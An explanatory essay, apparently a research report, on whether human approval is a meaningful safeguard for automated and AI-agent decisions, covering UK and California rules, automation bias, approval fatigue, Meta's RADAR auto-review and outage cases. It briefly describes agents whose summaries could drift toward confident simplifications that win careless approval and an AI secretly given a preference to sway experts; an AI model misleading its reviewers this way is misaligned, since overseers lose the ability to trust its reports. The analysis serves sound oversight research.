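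On 31 March 2026, the ICO published *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, its draft guidance on human review of automated decisions. The law firm Edwin Coe, in *AI and recruitment*, expected a final version later that year. For every decision about a person, the ICO expects a reviewer to understand the system's logic and limitations, consider the relevant data, and have the authority to change the outcome before it takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because some people would never get a review, and helping to design the system doesn't count as review.

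Organisations can easily fall short of this standard without realising it. When the ICO examined employers' use of automated recruitment tools, most employers believed the tools only supported human decisions. *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO's account of its findings, describes a manager who sees each candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score. The manager was trained to review every candidate, but in practice reads the green applications and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO would treat those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager uses the same screen to make real decisions about the green candidates.

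Surveys are unlikely to reveal this problem, because the recruiting manager could truthfully have reported checking the AI's output. In research cited by the ICO's impact assessment, 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its output and only 2% reported no oversight.

California uses a similar test. The California Privacy Protection Agency adopted its rules in July 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to meet the requirements for that technology, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

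The rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that, to show its technology doesn't do this, a business needs a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Without such a reviewer, the business must notify people and, with some exceptions, offer them either an opt-out or a human appeal. Colorado's new law, which takes effect on the same day, is broader. It covers tools that "materially influence" a decision, so adding a competent reviewer doesn't by itself take a tool outside the law.

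### Which low-stakes decisions fall outside these rules

Releasing a new version of a room-booking tool or a redesigned search page isn't a decision about a person, so the data protection rules on automated decisions don't apply. Such releases wouldn't normally fall within the AI Act's high-risk category either. Even a decision about an individual may be too minor for the data protection rules on automated decisions to apply. The ICO gives the example of a video service that recommends programmes from a customer's viewing history without human involvement, which usually has no significant effect on the customer.

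California's rules are narrower still, covering only decisions about finance, housing, education, employment and healthcare by businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million. Most choices about ordinary software changes, page designs and small discretionary programmes therefore fall outside all of these rules, so organisations can decide for themselves whether to require human approval.

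With some decisions, it is harder to tell whether the effect on people would be significant. A retailer's refusal of a £10 voucher rarely would be, but the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) says discriminatory offers might. It also warns that a decision with little effect on most people can matter more to someone at risk, such as a child. If an organisation can't reliably identify the people a decision would seriously affect, the ICO advises it to apply the safeguards to everyone subject to that decision.

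The rules can also start to apply after a system is in place, if its scores are put to a new use. A score for a proposed code change is about the code. But if a manager set bonuses from each engineer's average score without looking any further, that would be an automated decision about pay, much like the ICO's example of a factory worker whose wages depend on an algorithm's predictions of productivity.

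### A working test

An organisation that isn't bound by these laws can still borrow from them. Under all of them, a reviewer needs competence, relevant information and the authority to change the outcome. A reviewer also needs time, because the other three are of little use to someone with hundreds of cases to clear in a morning. The last item in the table, a record of refusals, lets an organisation check whether its reviewers ever use their authority.

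| Requirement | Evidence to look for | The booking-tool engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | She can explain what the score predicts and name a fault it would miss | She may not know that it predicts only major incidents |
| Information | She can see the change, its test results and past incidents | She has the test log but no incident history |
| Time | Her reviews take longer when changes are harder | She has two minutes, whatever the change |
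| Authority to refuse | She can hold a release without damaging her standing | It depends on how her manager reacts to delays |
| Record of refusals | The log shows what she refused, why, and what happened next | The log shows only approvals |

Reviewers need more than formal authority to override a system. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) summarises earlier ICO advice that they must also be confident nobody will penalise them for doing so. The Allegheny workers needed a supervisor's approval to reject mandatory labels, yet they rejected about a third of them, so an extra approval step doesn't necessarily stop people from overriding a system.

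The same ICO advice recommends monitoring for reviewers who routinely agree with the system and can't show that they have assessed its output. But a low refusal rate doesn't prove carelessness. "Low risk" labels are nearly always right, so a reviewer might accept 200 of them without making a mistake. A more useful measure is whether reviewers refuse wrong advice more often than right advice. In Allegheny, workers declined to investigate 34% of all cases displayed as mandatory and 43% of those displayed that way by mistake. The difference is modest, but it shows some ability to tell good advice from bad. Most organisations will never have recalculated scores to compare with, so they need to record the reason for each refusal and check what happened afterwards.

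Many refusals can also mean that the system is at fault. In *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the ICO suggests that an organisation should look for problems in its system if human reviewers regularly change decisions that people challenge.

### Whether awareness of automation bias is enough

Article 14 refers to awareness of automation bias, but people can know about a bias and still have it. Skitka's students often followed their automated aid even though they knew it could be wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier note that psychologists understand automation bias mainly as a problem of attention, with causes that include tiredness, workload and screen design. Telling a tired reviewer about the bias doesn't reduce her workload. Laux and Ruschemeier also see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a simple notification requirement, which a paragraph in the instructions could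 satisfy.

They also think the Act is wrong to put the duty on the provider, or at least on the provider alone. The provider has to enable awareness of automation bias, but the deployer decides how many cases each reviewer handles and how much training she gets. The duty would also be difficult to enforce, because a single bad decision rarely proves that automation bias was the cause, and for many decisions nobody can say for certain what the unbiased answer would have been. A court might have to rely on experts who examine the conditions of the review, for example by checking time stamps for signs that reviewers weren't paying attention.

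Laux and Ruschemeier read the duty more strictly. They argue that, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, providers should have to take measures that make automation bias less likely, and deployers should share the duty to enable awareness of that bias as far as they control its causes. This reading is reasonable, though the Act's wording doesn't compel it. It also makes the case for human decision-makers easier to defend, since a supporter can accept that warnings do little and ask for fewer cases per reviewer instead. It wouldn't satisfy critics who think that oversight rules give flawed tools undeserved legitimacy.

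Measures against automation bias can also go too far and lead reviewers to reject good advice. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act may implicitly accept some additional human error in order to keep decisions in human hands. That trade-off may be reasonable when someone's education or liberty is at stake. It is harder to justify for a room-booking tool, where no one's rights depend on who approves the release, so nothing offsets the loss when a reviewer wrongly blocks a good change.

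## The case that human approval is a weak safeguard

Critics of human approval doubt that giving reviewers more time and fewer cases would make it a reliable safeguard. They argue that automation weakens the skills people need to check it, and that an approval step that catches few problems can do harm by reassuring everyone else.

### Skills that fade without practice

Much of the argument goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Bainbridge, a psychologist, described designers who regard human operators as unreliable and so automate every task they can. The operators keep the tasks that the designers couldn't automate, and also have to watch the system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires knowledge that people gain by acting and seeing what happens, and lose if they rarely use it. An experienced operator who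 has only watched for a long time may have lost much of that knowledge by the time she has to step in, when the plant is behaving strangely and the work is harder than usual.

Bainbridge also cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happened. Managers sometimes made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. They can fill in an approval log just as inattentively. Bainbridge called monitoring the computer "an impossible task" because a company installs it to make better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether those decisions are right.

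Release decisions differ from plant control in ways that help the reviewer. She sees one change at a time, and if a release goes wrong, her team can usually roll it back without emergency skills. Bainbridge herself thought that a plant should shut down automatically wherever this was simple and cheap. But reviewers still need practice to recognise faults, and generative AI may give them less of it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites research showing that office work is shifting from producing material to checking AI output.

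Direct evidence of skill loss comes mostly from jobs other than engineering. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites studies of airline pilots and of doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI assistance. Flying by hand and spotting growths on a screen are quite different from reading code, so these studies give reason to look for skill loss among engineers but don't measure it.

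Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. She also pointed out that the most successful systems might need the most operator training, because their operators rarely step in. Few companies would pay for such training to protect a non-critical system like a room-booking tool.

### Oversight rules that reassure without protecting

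Green (2021) extended the argument to public policy in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other texts on how officials should oversee algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by software, 14 stressed that officials could use their own discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input.

Green argued that none of these approaches reliably protects people. An agency can escape a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Discretion helps only if people override the right recommendations, and most of the research he reviewed found that they don't. For instance, judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. Requirements for meaningful review may not work either, because explanations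 can increase people's trust in wrong advice, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it.

This challenges the idea that competence, information and authority make a reviewer effective. Green acknowledged that workers at the Allegheny hotline corrected many wrong scores, but he treated this as an exception. He was writing about decisions such as sentencing, where officials have strong views about punishment. An engineer is unlikely to have similar reasons for overruling a "low risk" label, but Green's evidence on explanations and training is more likely to apply to her.

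Green's other objection is that ineffective oversight makes flawed tools look acceptable. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as it didn't determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green found this reasoning circular, since a score serves a purpose only if it can change decisions, and then it needs to be good enough to do so. He argued that if officials distrust a tool so much that they want people to overrule it regularly, they should improve it or stop using it.

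Green did not want to hand the decisions to software. He proposed institutional oversight, which has two stages:

1. An agency explains in writing why an algorithm suits the decision. It also provides evidence that the algorithm improves human decisions and that any planned human oversight works.
2. The public reviews the explanation, and the agency can't use the algorithm until it has received democratic approval.

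A company could borrow the first stage, which would require it to show that its reviewers catch faults before it counted their approval as a safeguard. A public vote on a booking tool's risk score would be absurd. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that scholars now apply Green's argument to the AI Act's oversight duty.

### Taking the blame for a system's failure

When a system with a human approver fails, people tend to blame the approver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology and its owners at the expense of the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over what happened.

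One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water, so they switched off the backup pumps, and part of the reactor core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and the operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which was misleading. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters that set off the accident. Elish found a similar mismatch between blame and control in the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009.

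She argued that blaming the operators diverted attention from the people who designed the control room and ran the plant, though she did not deny that the operators made serious mistakes. Responsibility can shift in the same way in low-stakes work, where the penalty may be an awkward meeting or a poor appraisal. If the booking tool fails, the log will show which engineer approved the change, but not which manager gave her two minutes to review it or who decided that the score should ignore small faults.

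### Who signs and who shapes the decision

The person who signs a decision has formal authority over it, but real authority belongs to whoever ranked the options, chose the evidence and set the default. Tony Bader, a technology executive, describes this gap in *The autonomy paradox* (2026), a World Economic Forum opinion article that mentions a credit officer studying a risk score.

Suppose the credit officer has 60 loan applications to decide in an afternoon. Software has sorted them by risk, reduced each file to three reasons and preselected "decline" for the bottom 20. To change any of these decisions, she must suspect that something is missing, open the full file and write a justification, whereas accepting the default takes one click. If the software leaves out the fact that an applicant's missed payments all date from one hospital stay, she may never learn that she had a reason to reconsider.

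A release manager can be in the same position. If a tool shows him ten changes and hides the 90 that it scored as safe, he has no influence over most of what his company releases that day. For the ten he does see, the tool's designers have decided whether he gets the full test log or a one-sentence summary. Bias in the ranking or summary would affect his decisions before he had formed a view. Researchers have tested whether experts notice this kind of bias by using an AI that had secretly been given a preference.

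Bader recommends that companies record what the system ranked, filtered and set as the default, as well as who approved the result. He also wants employees to have a practical way to disagree, and companies to protect the work that teaches junior staff judgment. He offers no experiment showing that these changes help. Recording the defaults would at least help an investigator see whether a bad decision originated in the reviewer's judgment or in what the system showed her.

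### AI agents and the people who supervise them

AI agents, which take many steps towards a goal with little human direction, make it harder still to see how a decision came about. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that agents make oversight difficult and weaken the abilities it requires. An agent may edit files, run commands and revise its plan faster than anyone can follow. Its user has to approve its requests while working on her own task, and repeated requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which she stops paying close attention.

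Mitchell and colleagues draw on other researchers' studies and on users' own accounts. In one study, experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. In another, people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced brain connectivity, but that doesn't establish that they would be worse at reviewing a software change. The evidence that people take shortcuts is therefore stronger than the evidence of lasting harm to their abilities.

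Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use human approval as a sign that an agent has done well. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident, simplified summaries, which make careless approval more likely. This is a prediction, and Mitchell and colleagues do not report a case in which the whole loop occurred.

Unlike critics who would drop human approval, they want to repair it. They propose these measures:

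| Purpose | Proposed measures |
|---|---|
| Make reviewers think | Record a view before seeing the agent's; choose whether and when to see its output; answer questions such as what evidence would change their mind; verify consequential steps explicitly, sometimes choosing between alternatives |
| Save attention for decisions that need it | Limit what the agent can do without approval; review related actions as a batch, with a second reviewer if necessary; automate checks that need no judgement; design screens that direct attention to likely problems |
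| Monitor the oversight | Track review times, disagreement and requests for more information; plant known errors; give agents test tasks, including impossible ones; check whether an agent's style changes as users tire; audit past decisions and compare agents' summaries with their logs; have other agents watch for weak oversight; adapt the agent to the user's behaviour |
| Maintain skills | Do the work regularly without AI; practise judging AI output sceptically; learn to notice lapses in one's own attention |
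| Reduce fatigue | Enforce breaks; rotate people between tasks, or between assisted and unassisted work; divide long or high-stakes oversight into shifts |
| Design the reviewer's role | Choose reviewers with relevant expertise; exclude anyone who benefits from approval; remove output targets that discourage scrutiny; reward good oversight |

Some of these measures have drawbacks. Monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could use the data to judge performance. Reviewers who know that managers are timing them might leave the page open for longer. For a booking tool, the whole programme would probably cost more than the faults it prevented.

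One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks her to authorise steps in a plan that is still unfolding. They think agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. There are some signs of adaptation, though. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, a summary of research on the coding agent Claude Code, reports that experienced users approve actions automatically more often than new users but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to be changing how they supervise the agent rather than ceasing to supervise it.

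### How often people approve AI's work

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. About a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests altogether.

As with "low risk" labels, a high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean reviewers are careless, since most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. Suppose that 10 requests in 1,000 are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would refuse only those 10 and approve 99%. A careless reviewer who refused 30 requests at random would have a lower approval rate, 97%, but would stop fewer than one of the dangerous requests on average.

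The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before it starts work, so they will evidently refuse an AI when the question seems worth their attention. Some of those rejections may reflect a change of mind or a preference for another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch errors either.

Figures from GitHub, a site where developers share code and review one another's changes, are also easy to misread. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) compared 567 changes written with AI agents and 567 written by people. Projects accepted 83.8% of the AI-written changes and 91.0% of the human ones. Of the accepted changes, 54.9% of the AI-written ones and 58.5% of the human ones needed no revision, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers were therefore no more willing to accept AI-written changes without revision than human-written ones.

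Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 AI-written changes. AI tools alone carried out 59% of the reviews that were recorded. But in projects that received both AI-written and human-written changes, their counts show that a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the AI-written changes and 31% of the human-written ones. The reviews differed more. About a quarter of people's comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI tool, compared with fewer than 2% on human-written ones. Duma and colleagues warn against treating a missing review as missing oversight, since a developer may have read the code carefully before submitting it.

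### What weak oversight still catches

To measure how often people catch errors, Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers use Claude Code and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

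This is strong evidence that people can miss obvious dangers in a stream of routine requests. It probably exaggerates the problem for engineers reviewing their own team's work, because the testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing manual approval with its automated check.

Defenders of human approval can reply that catching 13.6% of faults is better than catching none. In the earlier example of 10,000 changes, 50 of them harmful, reviewers with that catch rate would stop about seven. At two minutes per change, they would spend 333 hours, or almost 50 hours for each fault they stopped. That would be worthwhile if each fault would have taken 2,000 hours to repair, but not if the faults only double-booked rooms.

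The value of human approval also depends on what other checks would catch. The automated check in Anthropic's study missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers had refused only six of those. Adding their refusals would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. People may add more when noticing the fault requires local knowledge, such as the engineer's knowledge of the afternoon's conference, which a plainly dangerous command doesn't test.

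Ordinary code review gives defenders of human approval better support. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* found that developers fixed bugs in 102 of the 475 accepted AI-written changes, about one in five, between submission and acceptance. Automated tests or the author's own second look may have prompted some of those fixes, and developers often used AI to help with revisions. Still, releasing every change as first submitted would have let those bugs through.

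Defenders also argue that removing the approver removes accountability, because nobody would have to explain why a particular change went ahead. Elish would answer that blaming someone without control is not accountability. An organisation could hold the manager who set the threshold responsible. The manager has more control over the system, but couldn't explain one change among thousands as well as an approver who had read it. The approver's explanation is worth keeping only if the approver did read the change.

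Measuring how many errors reviewers catch in real workflows could settle much of this dispute. An organisation could plant known faults among the changes its reviewers normally see, make sure none could reach users, and count how many the reviewers stopped. It would also need to count the good changes they wrongly refused and the faults that automated tests would have caught anyway. Bainbridge warned that adding artificial failures would make operators distrust a system, so the planted faults would have to be rare, and a precise estimate would take a long time to obtain. If reviewers caught seven of 50 planted faults, for example, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 26%.

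## The case for automating low-risk changes that can be undone

People who favor releasing low-risk changes automatically argue that it lets reviewers spend more time on the risky ones. In the earlier example, reviewers spend 333 hours on 10,000 changes and stop about seven of the 50 harmful ones. Suppose the company instead releases the 9,000 "low risk" changes automatically and reviewers spend the same hours on the 1,000 flagged ones. Each flagged change then gets 20 minutes instead of two. Thirty of the flagged changes are harmful, so reviewers need to catch only 23% of those to stop seven again. With ten times as long for each change, they could reasonably be expected to catch more.

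The other 20 harmful changes would reach users without anyone reading them first. Supporters accept this because a team can usually undo such changes quickly and easily. Their argument depends on whether the model is good at identifying changes that nobody needs to read, and whether rolling back a change ends the harm.

### Whether people improve on a model's predictions

Psychologists have compared expert judgement with simple statistical formulas since the 1950s. The formulas usually did at least as well, and experts who could overrule them often made the predictions worse. Green reached a similar conclusion in a review of research on officials and algorithms.

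*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people, an AI, and the two together performed the same task. It reports each difference in performance as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the usual spread of results. A positive number means people and AI together did better than the comparison.

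| People and AI together, compared with | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone, all tasks | −0.23 |
| The better of the two alone, where that was the AI | −0.54 |
| The better of the two alone, where that was people | +0.46 |
| The better of the two alone, in choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| The better of the two alone, in creating content | +0.19 (could be chance) |

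People did better with an AI's help, but when the AI was better at the task than they were, combining the two usually gave worse results than using the AI alone. One research team used the same design for several tasks. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. When it was identifying birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

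Approving a release means choosing between set options, and human-AI combinations did worse on that kind of task. At Meta, the risk model also identified dangerous changes better than the experts' lists did. An engineer who knows about this afternoon's conference may still be the better judge of her own change. The meta-analysis also uses the results to identify the better performer, whereas a company has to decide in advance which one to trust.

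Later work is mixed, but the largest study supports the original finding. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing AI, notes that the loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022–23. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), the language model GPT-4o was right 71% of the time on its own, and people working with it did better.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53). In the 171 results that also covered AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35). AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors probably remain.

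The new analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. That comparison was exploratory, and the 2024 analysis included only three experiments of this kind. But the comparison is the closest match to what supporters of automation propose, which is to have software handle some changes and people handle others.

### How RADAR decides which changes to approve

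Meta divides the work this way with RADAR, short for Risk Aware Diff Auto Review. Adams and colleagues explain that code was arriving faster than people could read it. In one year, code per human-landed diff rose by 105.9% and diffs per developer rose by 51%. AI agents accounted for more than 80% of the growth in diffs. If both figures describe the same diffs, each developer was adding about three times as much code. The share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours was falling, and some large groups had thousands waiting.

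RADAR first checks where a diff came from. Some come from codemods, scripts that make the same kind of change in many places. Others come from RACER, an AI tool that writes diffs by following "runbooks", prompts prepared for a single type of task, such as deleting unused code.

| Source of the diff | Main conditions | Default risk threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Codemod with fixed rules | Engineers approve the script once | None |
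| Codemod that uses a language model | Every diff needs a risk score and an AI review | P20 |
| RACER runbook | The same, plus a clean record and a daily cap | P50 for runbooks on an approved list, P20 for others |
| Person | The same score and AI review, plus checks on the author's role and experience | P5 |

A runbook must have caused no incidents in the past 60 days, had few diffs reverted or rejected in that time, and landed enough diffs to be judged on. The daily cap ranges from 10 to 2,000 diffs, which limits the damage a faulty runbook can do before someone notices. Meta permanently bars some runbooks that have caused incidents or that touch sensitive code.

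The thresholds are looser for software than for people, probably because a runbook does one narrow job repeatedly and has a track record at it, while an engineer's next diff could do anything.

A diff from an AI source then has to pass three layers of checks:

1. Fixed rules exclude open-source code, code subject to US financial-reporting controls, and anything that needs additional reviews.
2. The diff's risk score must fall within the threshold.
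3. A language model reads the changed code. It approves the diff only if every change belongs to a safe category, such as formatting or added tests, and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. A single sign of risk, such as a possible bug, sends the diff to a person.

An approved diff waits for a period that Meta can adjust before it lands, and a person can still reject it during that time. This protects users only if someone looks at the diff, and RADAR has reviewed as many as 25,000 diffs in a day.

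Diffs written by engineers follow a different route. If a diff passes the first set of checks, its author can land it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. If it also passes a stricter set, it needs no human review unless the author asks for one. One department loosened its threshold for automated diffs so far that the risk score hardly mattered, and the decision depended mostly on the language model.

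### What RADAR's results show

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 diffs and landed 331,720. Compared with other diffs, RADAR-reviewed diffs caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate, and engineers reverted them at a third of the rate.

RADAR selects safe changes, so these comparisons don't show that its reviews are better than people's. In Meta's 2024 test of its risk score, the safer half of diffs caused 11.5% of the incidents. Even without RADAR, then, a diff in that half was about an eighth as likely to cause an incident as one in the riskier half. RADAR also favours changes such as formatting and the removal of unused code, which would widen the gap. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that their figures are not causal estimates.

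The rates are also per diff reviewed, and RADAR itself landed only 62% of those. If none of the rest landed, the incident rate among landed diffs would be about one thirty-first of the rate for other diffs, and the revert rate just over half. The true figures are probably between these and the rates per diff reviewed, since people may have landed many of the diffs that RADAR passed to them.

Meta also relaxed RADAR's risk threshold from P25 to P50, after which the approval rate reached 60.31%. Adams and colleagues conclude that this did not reduce safety. But they report reverts and incidents for all 535,290 diffs together, not separately for the periods before and after the change, so they could have missed a modest increase in faults.

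Adams and colleagues write that the median time to close a RADAR diff was "over 330%" lower than for human-reviewed diffs, which is impossible because a duration cannot fall by more than 100%. They may mean that human-reviewed diffs took 330% longer, which would make RADAR's time about 77% shorter. They also report that the median time diffs spent waiting for and undergoing review was 35% lower.

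Experts at Meta examined the incidents and apparently judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. This judgement, reported in a footnote, may be the strongest evidence in RADAR's favour. If it is right, removing the reviewer did no harm in those cases, although it is hard to tell in hindsight what a reviewer would have noticed.

Meta could get a better answer by sending a random half of the diffs that RADAR approves to human reviewers as well, then comparing the two halves. But incidents may be too rare for this to work quickly. If other diffs cause incidents about as often as in the 2024 test, RADAR's 535,290 diffs would have caused only about 18. That is about nine per half, too few to show whether human review prevents a third of them. Reverts are usually more common, so counting them would give an answer sooner.

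Such a test would still leave out part of the argument for automation, that reviewers use the time they save to examine risky changes more carefully. Adams and colleagues measured how quickly diffs moved, not whether people found more faults in the diffs they still reviewed. They also note that engineers learn about one another's code by reviewing it. They think RADAR's effect on this learning is acceptable for now but could become a problem as automation expands.

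Amazon took the opposite approach to AI-written code. During an outage in March, customers could not check out or see prices, which Amazon attributed to a software deployment (Fortune, 2026). An internal briefing described a "trend of incidents" involving AI-assisted changes, and The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer's approval for such changes. Amazon disputes that AI was the main problem, saying that only one incident involved AI tools and that faulty AI-written code was not the cause (Wharton, *Governing AI Agents*). Neither company has published a comparison of how many faults the two policies prevent per hour of review.

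### What a canary group can miss

Rollback helps only if somebody, or some monitoring tool, notices the fault. Suppose a shop tries its redesigned search page on a canary group of 10,000 users, 200 of whom use screen readers. Each user makes one request, and 1% of requests normally fail. The new page triples the error rate for screen-reader users to 3% and doesn't affect anyone else. The expected numbers of errors are:

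- old page: 10,000 × 0.01 = 100
- new page: 9,800 × 0.01 + 200 × 0.03 = 104

Even if nothing changed, the total would typically vary by about 10 from one group of this size to another:

√(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 10

An increase of four is well within that range, so the canary would almost certainly pass. If the shop then released the page to a million users, screen-reader users would get about 600 errors instead of 200, and nothing would trigger a rollback.

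Counting errors separately for screen-reader users would help, but perhaps not enough. Those in the canary group would have about six errors, compared with two in a control group of the same size, and such small numbers often differ by chance. The table shows how large the canary group would need to be, assuming an equally large control group, for a standard test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the problem.

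| What the shop compares | Canary group needed |
|---|---|
| Errors among all users | About 1 million users |
| Errors among screen-reader users only | About 38,000 users, including 760 with screen readers |

The shop could also recruit more screen-reader users into the canary group, but somebody has to think of it first. An engineer who tried the new page with a screen reader might find the fault in a few minutes. In this case, a little human judgement before the release helps more than extensive measurement afterwards.

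Some harms don't appear during the test. If the new page makes the returns policy harder to find, sales might rise in the first week, but complaints might start a month later when customers try to send things back. By then, the shop would have extended the page to everyone. Restoring the old page would stop new complaints, but it would not win back customers who had already left.

### When a rollback comes too late

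The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 shows how much damage can remain after a fast rollback. CrowdStrike, whose security software runs on customers' computers, released a routine configuration update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July and withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then the update had crashed what The Hacker News (2024) described as millions of Windows devices. Withdrawing it protected computers that hadn't received it but did not repair those that had crashed. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows software was back online on 29 July, ten days later.

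The update used 21 inputs, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20, so the software crashed when it tried to read the 21st. An automated validator had approved the update because it also expected 21. Four earlier updates of the same type had worked only because they accepted any value for the last input and so never read it.

CrowdStrike released the faulty update because an earlier stress test had gone well, four earlier updates had caused no trouble, and the company trusted its validator. No AI risk score was involved, but a model or a runbook rule that relied on past success could make the same mistake. A clean record is weak evidence that a change is safe if the change uses part of the software for the first time.

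Security software on millions of computers is a critical system, but CrowdStrike treated this type of update as less risky than a new version of its software. It released new versions in stages, starting with its own computers, and has since introduced staged releases for these updates too.

Cloudflare, which handles internet traffic for many websites, made a similar misjudgement about a change that looked even safer. On 5 December 2025, its engineers were gradually releasing a security improvement when they found that an internal testing tool didn't support it (Cloudflare, 2025). Customers didn't use the tool, so the engineers switched it off through a system that updates every server within seconds. This exposed a bug that had existed for years, and websites accounting for about 28% of the traffic Cloudflare serves began returning errors. The engineers ended the outage after about 25 minutes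 by reversing the change.

Rollback worked well here, and a 25-minute outage might be tolerable for one small website. But the engineers had staged the rollout of the change they considered risky and not the one they considered harmless. The testing tool was non-critical, but the code that switched it off ran on the servers handling customers' traffic. An organisation that classifies changes by the tool's purpose, without checking what else they affect, can therefore automate the wrong ones. The booking tool would raise the same problem if it shared a login service with the payroll system.

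Slow faults are harder still to reverse because engineers may no longer know what to undo. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces a large Microsoft 365 outage in November 2026 to a hidden Windows defect that caused no disruption until planned maintenance, redirected traffic and peak demand coincided. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) describes the bug as months old, so a canary test lasting a few days would probably have missed it.

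A rollback can also be difficult even when the cause is clear. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) describes a Cloudflare cleanup job meant to remove unused internet addresses. The job treated an empty value as an instruction to remove all addresses and withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' addresses. Cloudflare took about six hours to restore service and promised to redesign its rollback process.

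These cases don't show how often routine changes fail, because successful releases rarely make the news. They also don't show that AI is making outages more common. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) lists nine outages reported in less than a week of November 2026. Bank executives and the US National Security Agency (NSA) had reportedly told Congress that the outages were related to fixing security vulnerabilities. Hochstein found explicit reports of such work for only one outage, the NSA's own.

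Cloudflare responded to its outages by automating more, with tighter controls. It reports that it now releases most configuration changes in stages, monitors them, and reverses them automatically if they cause problems. AI tools check all new code against company rules, and a person must review anything that appears to break one. These tools select code for human review, while the AI in RADAR can also exempt changes from it.

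### Whether an AI reviewer is an independent check

RADAR's layers offer the most protection if they miss different harmful changes. Suppose that 50 changes are harmful and the first check misses 10 of them. If a second check also misses 20% of harmful changes, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, it will catch eight of those 10, and two will be released. If it accepts whatever the first check has approved, all 10 will be released.

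Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested whether language models defer to other software in this way. They asked models to find security flaws in C and C++ functions and gave them notes in the style of a static-analysis tool, which examines code without running it. Some notes were false assurances that a missing safety check was present, and others were false alarms that an existing check was missing. The researchers compared each false note with true notes about the same part of the code, so any difference in the results came from whether the note was true, rather than from the presence of a note. They ran 16,572 audits with 11 model configurations from four companies.

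False assurances hurt accuracy more than false alarms did. One model, deepseek-chat, found 75% of the flawed functions when the notes were true but only 64% when they contained false assurances. For two other models, the drop was 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy and sometimes improved it, because a model that searched for a supposedly missing check usually found it.

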